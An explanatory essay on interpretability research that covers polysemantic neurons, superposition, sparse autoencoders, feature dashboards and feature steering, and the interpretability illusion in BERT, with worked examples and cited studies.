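Most attempts at text optimization targeted single neurons, the unit researchers had inherited from the image work. But even in InceptionV1, a neuron doesn't always represent one thing. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e, or 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the optimized pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They call such neurons polysemantic.

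As early as 2017, *Feature Visualization* described this neuron as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. The obvious alternative was to study other directions in a layer's activations, but nobody on the team knew how to find the meaningful ones, so they kept working with neurons.

### Why polysemantic neurons block circuit reading

To interpret the weight between two neurons, a researcher has to know what each neuron detects. If each detects five unrelated things, the weight connects 25 pairs of them, and the researcher can't tell from the weight which pairs the network uses and which are side effects.

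InceptionV1 also mixes some features after separating them. Layer mixed4c has a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The mixing therefore can't come from a failure to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They named this arrangement superposition.

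The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of another small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

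### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how a network can store more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values can be negative, and has to represent three features: dogs, cars and clocks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that if the features are equally important and equally rare, the best way to store all three is to point them at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

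- dog = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- clock = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each neuron's value depends on more than one feature. The first is positive for dogs and negative for cars and clocks, and the second is positive for cars and negative for clocks. But each feature has its own direction, given by two numbers, one for each neuron. To measure how much of a feature is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the products and turns any negative result into zero.

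| Present in the image | Values of the two neurons | Sums for dog, car, clock | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer represents one feature at a time perfectly, two at half strength and three not at all. This triangular arrangement works better when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of images, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004. Giving dogs and cars a neuron each and always guessing the average for clocks has an error of 0.0475, about twelve times as large. If each feature is present in half of all images, the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25.

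### Toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out whether such arrangements arise without anyone designing them. The input x is a list of artificial features. Each one is zero with probability S, which they call the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

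x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to feature i. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features, two hidden dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

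The explanation is clearest for a version of the network that doesn't turn negative results into zero. Its loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second is the interference between features whose directions aren't at right angles. In this linear version, the interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Turning negative results into zero changes the balance, because negative interference then costs nothing when only one feature is present. In the triangle, every pair of directions has a product of −0.5, so all the interference is of this harmless kind.

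Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons. When the inputs were usually active, each neuron handled one input. As the inputs were active less often, some neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did.

Real networks differ from these toy models in many ways, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results generalize. They suspect that the geometric shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) later refined the theory by distinguishing partial representation, in which the network still drops some features, from full representation, in which it keeps them all.

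The theory does fit the observation that InceptionV1's later layers, which detect rarer things, contain more polysemantic neurons. A floppy ear, for example, is less common than an edge. Features in language can be much rarer. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about modestly famous people, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. If superposition increases with rarity, studying neurons one by one should work best in the early layers of an image network, where the Circuits team had understood the most.

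### Why training for sparse neurons isn't enough

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train networks without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. The first seemed the cleanest, and many of the same researchers at Anthropic spent a lot of time on it. They expected networks without superposition to perform worse but be easy to interpret.

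Bricken and colleagues report that even networks in which only one neuron fires at a time had polysemantic neurons. To explain why, they give the example of a network with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The training text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, only one of which is present at a time. Each is followed by its own token, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct token.

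If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three:

¼ · ln 1 + ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two:

½ · ln 2 + ½ · ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training can favor a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one, because the neuron with two meanings can give a lower loss. This can happen without superposition, when no other neuron helps represent those meanings. Preventing superposition therefore isn't enough to prevent polysemantic neurons.

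The example depends on the loss function. If the network were trained to minimize the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both arrangements would have a loss of 0.5. Language models aren't trained on squared error, but a separate network that analyzes their activations can be.

### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was and looked for its features afterwards. They assumed that a layer's activations x are approximately a sum of feature directions:

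x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. The directions are the same for all inputs, unlike the groups of neurons in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which applied to only one photograph. There are usually more directions than neurons.

Finding the activations of 4,096 features from only 512 neurons looks impossible, since infinitely many combinations would give the same sum. It becomes possible only because the researchers assume that few features are active at a time. Even then, finding the best combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder. It has two parts. The encoder computes the feature activations:

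f(x) = max(0, Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

The decoder uses them to reconstruct the neurons' activations:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions dᵢ, and b_d and bₑ are learned constants. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features. Each direction has length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

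The triangle shows why the penalty helps the autoencoder find the right directions. If the autoencoder describes the car vector (−0.5, 0.87) using directions that match the two neurons, it needs a total activation of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. If it has learned the car direction itself, it needs only 1.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods for this kind of problem but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can learn from very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the language model can't use. The autoencoder's encoder computes weighted sums and sets negative ones to zero, much as the model's layers do, so it should be about as good as those layers at picking out features.

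### What the autoencoder found

The researchers studied a single-layer language model with 512 neurons in its feed-forward stage. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. The main run had 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers reduced the number of inactive features by periodically resetting unused ones to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

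One of the features responds to Arabic script, and someone examining neurons one at a time would have missed it. Bricken and colleagues looked for a neuron that responds to Arabic script, but only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 top-activating examples, and it had just one such example. The feature combines many neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

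Most features seem to be spread over many neurons like this. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that a single neuron largely accounted for 4% of the features and a group of two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over more than ten neurons. In blind ratings of the original autoencoder, features were also much easier to interpret than neurons.

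To measure how much the features leave out, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's predictions worsened 21% as much as they do when the whole layer is set to zero, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest autoencoder recovered 94.5%. These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because common features account for most of the contribution and rare ones are the hardest to find.

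By July 2024, the same team had extracted 13 million features from a version of Claude, Anthropic's large language model. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah estimates that this is at most a hundredth of the total. The team had found features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but none for individual streets and small coffee shops, which Claude also has information about.

### Newer versions

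The 2023 recipe is still in use. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns the 768 activations for each image patch into 8,192 features, with the same kind of encoder and a similar loss. The penalty in this loss also lowers the activations of features that should be active. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features directly. JumpReLU autoencoders set activations to zero only if they are below a learned threshold, and gated ones calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses the Top-k rule and adds a term to the loss that trains rarely used features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. This term serves the same purpose as resetting the rarely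 used features.

### Back to InceptionV1

Superposition was a hypothesis about InceptionV1 before anyone tested it on language models, so it was natural to try sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 too. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Most positions in a photograph show background and hardly activate anything, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

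The curve detectors were a good test because researchers already understood them well. Gorton repeated the experiment with drawn curves and found features that closely matched the known neurons, as well as the additional curve detectors that fill gaps between them. The Circuits team had missed these by examining neurons one at a time, even though curve detectors were the most thoroughly studied family of neurons in the network.

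The autoencoders also separated the meanings of some polysemantic neurons. The Circuits team hadn't been able to categorize unit 44 of layer conv2d1. Gorton's autoencoder split it into detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and certain striped patterns.

Unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split less cleanly, into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses.

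Gorton describes the work as a very early report with selected examples. InceptionV1 divides a layer into parallel branches, and to save computation, the main experiments covered only one of them, on the assumption that each feature would stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features extend across branches, so the first autoencoders must have missed some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with a Top-k method. It recommends building dashboards for all the features, like those researchers had developed for language models.

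### Optimizing images for the new unit

Gorton illustrated each feature with photographs from across its range of activation and with a picture made by the 2017 recipe. No new technique was necessary, because the encoder is just one more layer on top of the network. If p is a pixel value and xₖ is the activation of neuron k, the gradient of an active feature is

∂fᵢ/∂p = Σ Wₑ[i, k] · ∂xₖ/∂p

An active feature's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients that researchers were already using for neurons. When a feature is inactive, its gradient is zero, so the optimizer maximizes the weighted sum of the feature's inputs instead, as it does for neurons.

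Vegard Flovik's *SALVE* used this approach on ResNet-18, an image network that Flovik had adapted to distinguish ten classes of photographs. For one feature, the optimizer started from noise, produced circular shapes and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This is a fairly easy case because, with only ten classes, each class had a single feature strongly associated with it, so optimizing for the feature is similar to optimizing for "golf ball". Gorton's curve features are a better test because they don't correspond to any class.

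Even so, many researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to images now rely on real pictures. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) judges features by the images that activate them most, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains a part of an image by finding similar examples. Flovik also used photographs to identify a feature for towers, which fires on both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. These researchers could have optimized images instead, so working with text isn't the only reason researchers prefer real examples.

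For language models, Cardoso and colleagues also search for the input that maximizes fᵢ(x). The gradient passes back through the encoder and the language model to the token embeddings. As with neurons, the difficulty is that the optimization has to end with real tokens.

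## How is a language-model feature dashboard made and read?

Researchers can search a corpus for text that activates a feature, which avoids the problem of converting an optimized input into real tokens. A feature dashboard combines this text with statistics about the feature and its effect on the model's output. Researchers developed most of this format for neurons, before they had sparse-autoencoder features to display.

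### From sentence lists to a neuron viewer

In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) ran BERT on 82 million sentences. For each of 9,216 neurons, they kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest average activation and looked for words, grammatical patterns and sources that these sentences shared. For one neuron, 82.2% of the 10,000 sentences came from social media, which supplied about 2% of the corpus.

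They decided against the gradient method that Poerner and colleagues had used on image captions because it generates only text of a fixed length and needs tuning, which takes a lot of work with thousands of neurons. People also find it hard to work out from the generated text what a neuron responds to.

Averaging a neuron's activation over a sentence hides which word made the neuron fire. It probably also favors short sentences, because an average over a few words is more likely to be extreme. The sentences selected for a neuron that Oba and colleagues called the "noun neuron" were about a fifth as long as the average sentence in the corpus.

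*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) displayed activations token by token to test whether a change to the model made its neurons easier to interpret. Evaluators saw about 20 passages for each neuron, with the tokens where it fired shaded red. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, they had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. For models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models and about 60% in the modified ones.

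Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test. The strongest examples only show whether a neuron responds to one thing when it fires strongly, and after further experiments they doubted that they could infer much from this about its weaker activations.

In May 2023, OpenAI released a viewer with a page for every neuron in its version of GPT-2. Nick Cammarata and William Saunders built the viewer. Cammarata had previously labeled photographs by hand for research on curve detectors.

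### Building the page

That October, Bricken and colleagues published dashboards for the features of their one-layer model. Many later dashboards have similar panels, including those on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models.

To make the dashboards, a program runs the model on a corpus and passes its activations at each token through the autoencoder's encoder, which gives one number for every feature at every token. For one autoencoder with 131,072 features, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. That makes roughly 412 billion feature activations, almost all of them zero. One of these features is active on 0.003% of tokens, or about 94 in total, so a small random sample of the corpus would probably contain no examples of it.

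The program therefore keeps the passages with the highest activations. It can keep a running list for each feature and drop the weakest passage whenever it finds a stronger one, so it doesn't have to store everything.

A feature dashboard shows passages with weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, because many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to only one thing if you look just at the top examples. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. If the maximum is 11, activations between 5 and 6 get as much space as those between 0 and 1, although the weak ones are usually far more common.

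The program shades each token in a passage according to how strongly the feature activates on it. Without the shading, a reader might mistake the passage's topic for what the feature detects. For example, one of the team's larger autoencoders has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. The shading shows that such a feature fires on "the", and the surrounding words show the context.

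A histogram shows how often each level of activation occurs, which keeps a reader from treating the most extreme examples as typical. As with the curve detectors, researchers can also multiply each level's frequency by its activation to see whether the many weak activations contribute much to the total.

The next panel lists the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. In a one-layer model, the program calculates the effect by multiplying the feature's direction dᵢ by the layer's output weights W_out and then by the table W_U that turns the model's final vector into a logit for each token:

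effect on the logits ≈ W_U W_out dᵢ

This formula leaves out a normalization step, which Bricken and colleagues approximate. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they shift the results to make the median zero. No further layers follow in their model, so the formula covers nearly the whole effect. In a deeper model, it gives only the feature's direct effect, not its effect through later layers.

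The output tokens help to check that the feature reflects something the model learned and not just patterns in the text. When Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result, many of the autoencoder's features still responded to single tokens, such as "file". So text examples can be consistent even if the model has learned nothing. The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so output tokens that fit the text examples are separate evidence.

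The size of the effects matters too. Some tokens always come first in a ranking of promoted tokens, so the list alone doesn't show that a feature does anything. One feature on Neuronpedia raises the logit of "Dashboard" by 2.17 and has similar effects on "dashboards" and "DASH". The tokens it suppresses, such as "wine" and "Bitter", have no obvious theme, and none of their logits falls by more than 0.36. Another Neuronpedia page, for a feature of Google's Gemma 3, has no text examples, although the program searched about 122 million tokens of chat data. The page still lists ten promoted tokens, including "Resolved" and "tidy", with effects of at most 0.41.

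Finally, the program can test the effect of removing the feature. Bricken and colleagues set its activation to zero throughout a passage, run the rest of the model and record how the probability of each actual token changes. On their dashboards, a blue underline marks a token the model predicts worse without the feature, and a red one marks a token it predicts better. This catches cases where the calculated effects are misleading, for example because they are too small to matter or other features have already made those tokens very unlikely.

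### A feature for Arabic script

The dashboard for feature 3450 in Bricken and colleagues' main autoencoder shows text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script. The team studied this feature closely because a computer can easily recognize a script by its characters. A feature for fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to check automatically.

They gave each piece of text s the score

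log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

which is positive if the text is more probable in Arabic script than in the corpus as a whole. They then tested two things: whether the text is in Arabic script when the feature is active (specificity), and whether the feature is active when the text is in Arabic script (sensitivity).

The feature is very specific to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script's share of active tokens is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when the activation is above 5. Weak activations are therefore a poor sign of Arabic script, but they also have less effect on the output. Most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic script.

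Its sensitivity is lower. In a random sample, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second. Another feature fires on exactly the five missing prefixes, and a third fires on the first token of split characters. The correlation between the feature's activation and the script score was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

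No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the feature does. The feature combines many neurons, and the three weights largest in magnitude are all negative. The feature is associated with lower activations in those three neurons, so their top-activating examples would be the wrong place to look for it. Even for the neuron that correlates best with the feature, Arabic script makes up only a small fraction of the examples.

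The feature's effect on the output fits the text examples. The feature mostly promotes Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use. Given the numbers from 1 to 10, the model would normally continue counting, but it produced Arabic script when the feature was held at its highest observed activation.

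The Circuits team had asked similar questions about a curve detector in InceptionV1:

| Question | Curve detector | Arabic-script feature |
|---|---|---|
| What is present when it fires? | More than 800 hand-labeled images from the whole range | Text from the whole range, scored by script |
| Could it be responding to something else that is also present? | Optimized pictures and drawn curves | Comparison of different languages and scripts in real text |
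| Does it fire whenever the thing is present? | Drawn curves of many orientations and sizes | Correlation of 0.74 with the script score |
| What does it affect? | Weights to neurons for circles and spirals | Promoted tokens, removal, and holding the feature at a high value |

Optimized pictures helped rule out clocks as what the curve detector responds to, although clocks appeared in many of the photographs. The Arabic dashboard contains no optimized text, but the corpus contains useful comparisons. The feature fires on Farsi and Urdu, so it doesn't depend on the Arabic language. It also rarely fires strongly on other scripts, although the corpus presumably includes English articles about Arab countries. If two things almost always occur together in the corpus, a researcher would have to write test passages to separate them.

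The weights can also provide evidence, without relying on a corpus, about which inputs affect a neuron. The dashboards in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) show text at several levels of activation for 20 randomly chosen neurons. They also compare each neuron's incoming weights with the token embeddings to estimate which tokens excite or inhibit it.

The Arabic dashboard's main advantage is that it includes evidence of the feature's effect on the language model's output, which a researcher can read as a list of words. An optimized picture and a set of photographs don't show what a neuron does to the rest of the network, so the Circuits team had to get this from the weights.

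### Blinded ratings

To find out whether features like this one were typical, Adam Jermyn, a member of Bricken and colleagues' team, rated 162 randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the whole dashboard and then scored individual activation intervals, 412 in total. The score was the sum of:

- confidence in the interpretation (up to 3 points)
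- how well the highlighted tokens fit it (up to 5)
- how well the promoted output tokens fit it (up to 3)
- how specific it was (up to 3)

An interval could still earn one point if some promoted tokens didn't fit, as long as their effects were clearly smaller than those of the tokens that did. The maximum score was 14.

The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Intervals with stronger activations fit the interpretations better than those with weaker activations.

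A median of 0 means that at least half the neurons scored 0, so some could still be comprehensible. It is compatible with the finding in *Softmax Linear Units* that about 35% of ordinary neurons suggest a plausible rule, since the other 65% would be enough to make the median 0.

The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to dismiss, but it comes from one rater who had helped to develop the method. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because someone familiar with both kinds of dashboard could often guess which they were seeing. The ratings also measure only how well an explanation seems to fit. In the InceptionV1 experiments, participants had to predict which of two new photographs would activate a neuron more. An explanation that merely sounds good is less likely to pass that test.

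In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They compared 50 random features with 50 random neurons and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. In one autoencoder, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

### From causes to effects

Optimizing a picture is an experiment on the input, in which the optimizer changes the image and measures the neuron's response. The examples on a dashboard involve no such experiment. Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples also don't show that the feature affects the model's behavior, since a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function. Researchers therefore mostly experiment on language-model features by changing the feature and measuring the model's output.

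Templeton and colleagues call their version feature steering. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the vectors halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. To steer the model, they split each vector x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value c, and add the error back. All the other terms stay the same, so the new vector is

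x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

They make this change at every token and call it "clamping" the feature. The formula describes the removal experiment on the Arabic feature when c = 0, and the experiment with the numbers from 1 to 10 when c is the highest observed activation.

One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had no good way to measure the feature's sensitivity, but they tested it on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text.

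When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had interpreted the feature using only text on which it was active, yet the effect matched their interpretation in a conversation where the feature would normally be inactive.

A feature for errors in code shows how tests of the input and the output complement each other. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, so it doesn't just detect typos in code. These hand-written tests served some of the same purpose as the drawn curves used to test image neurons. When the researchers clamped the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they clamped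 it to a large negative value on code that did contain a bug, the model predicted the output that the correct code would have given.

Optimized pictures often activate a neuron more strongly than any photograph does, and steering has a similar weakness. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond the range they had observed on real text to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while they changed only one. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The bridge experiment shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but removing a feature from text where it is naturally active, as with the Arabic feature, is better evidence of what it normally contributes.

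Changing a neuron to see what happens also predates language-model dashboards. Olah had reported removing a dog-head detector from the image model InceptionV1. This method is more informative in a language model because the output is a whole text instead of a choice among fixed categories.

A feature's effects can also be quite different from the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. The feature makes sense only when you consider both its input and its output, because together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

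Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of several thousand features and neurons in four language models. Descriptions written from top-activating examples were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while those written from the output tokens were better at predicting the effect of steering. Descriptions that used both did best overall. The researchers also used the output tokens to find inputs that activated some seemingly inactive features. A panel of text examples may therefore be empty just because the corpus lacked text that activates the feature.

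Steering a model with a feature can provide good evidence about that feature even if it isn't the best way to control the model. *AxBench* reported that even simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that autoencoders can outperform such baselines.

### Public collections

Anyone can now look up features without training an autoencoder. Neuronpedia, created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets visitors search 50 million features and other directions. It covers models from GPT-2 to recent ones such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to *SAE Features* in the site's documentation, a dashboard also lists the neurons that correlate with the feature and lets visitors test the feature on their own text. A separate tool lets them steer models.

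Looking at 50 million dashboards for one minute each would take about 95 years without a break. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) write that researchers usually inspect top-activating examples, browse individual features or search for a concept they already have in mind. These methods work well for checking a specific idea but make it hard to notice an unexpected feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler propose a zoomable map, and built one for 36,864 features of a small model by grouping features with similar written descriptions.

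Even someone who browsed every feature would miss whatever the autoencoder didn't find. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder.

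## How far can top-activating text examples be trusted?

The examples on a dashboard depend on the corpus its makers searched. If another corpus would have produced examples with a different theme, the theme may reflect the corpus more than the feature.

### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this problem was common in BERT. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's 768 outputs at the marker that opens every BERT input. They treated each output as a neuron and looked up the sentences on which it was highest.

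Neuron 221's top-activating sentences showed different patterns in three datasets, and any one of these patterns would have looked convincing on its own. On the Quora questions, the neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

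Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets but only 14% of the random ones, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. However, the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct ones.

The researchers also tested random directions in the layer's activations, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top-activating examples for these directions. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a direction picked at random, so a pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the direction is one of the model's features.

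### Why the patterns change

The top-activating examples from one dataset can share a property that the feature doesn't represent. For comparison, the northernmost towns in Italy are German-speaking and those in Norway are fishing ports, but "north" means neither of these things. Texts that are close together in a model's activation space tend to be alike, and each dataset covers only part of that space.

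BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbors that share a topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among top-activating sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors in the corpus. The two sets of distances overlapped more than twice as much when the top-activating sentences shared a pattern as when they didn't. The four corpora in the study also occupy different regions of the vector space, so a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy.

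A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly among the top examples. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left these questions out. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some saw patterns much more readily than others. One found 0.56 patterns per set on average, and another found 1.6.

### Sampling more levels and more corpora

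Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for patterns across a neuron's whole activation range. They sorted the sentences by activation into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. In a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions have a meaning that holds across corpora. But the words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which a reader of ten top-activating sentences would hardly notice.

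Dashboards that sample from every level of activation solve only part of the problem. If all the examples come from novels, sampling more levels won't show what the feature does on computer code. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the illusion along these lines. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, using text from the Pile, a corpus of many smaller datasets. Each set of top examples came from at least two of these datasets, so a shared meaning is less likely to be a quirk of one source. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

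The BERT experiment also used one vector per sentence, so it lacked the token-by-token shading of a modern dashboard. Bolukbasi and colleagues left token-level vectors to future work. Researchers can avoid selecting examples by scoring every token in a corpus, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script, but they need a definition that a computer can check.

### Labels written by a language model

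Researchers had automated the labeling of neurons in image networks years before anyone did it for text. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used photographs in which people had marked the areas that show a concept, such as "dog" or "striped". For each neuron, they took the area A where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared it with the area L marked with the concept, over all the photographs:

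score = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L|

A concept's score is the area that A and L share, divided by the total area they cover. The neuron's label is the highest-scoring concept, if its score is above 0.04. The method can't find a concept that is missing from the list.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with free text in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their system, MILAN, takes the image regions E that activate a neuron most and searches for the description d that maximizes

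log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term penalizes descriptions that would suit almost any neuron.

Text suits this kind of automation because the reader can itself be a language model. A program can write a passage into a prompt together with the activation at each token. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, used this to label the neurons of GPT-2 in three steps:

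1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some text without activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a.

The score is

Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²)

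where the sums run over all tokens t, and s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The test resembles the experiments in which people had to predict a neuron's response to new photographs.

Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Explanations written by human contractors also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing can't have been the only problem. Many of the neurons probably had no short explanation.

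Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed scores that need less, based on yes-or-no questions. In "detection", a language model is given a label and a passage and classifies whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model classifies whether the highlighting fits the label. A label that names only the general topic can score well on detection, but fuzzing also tests whether the label identifies the right tokens.

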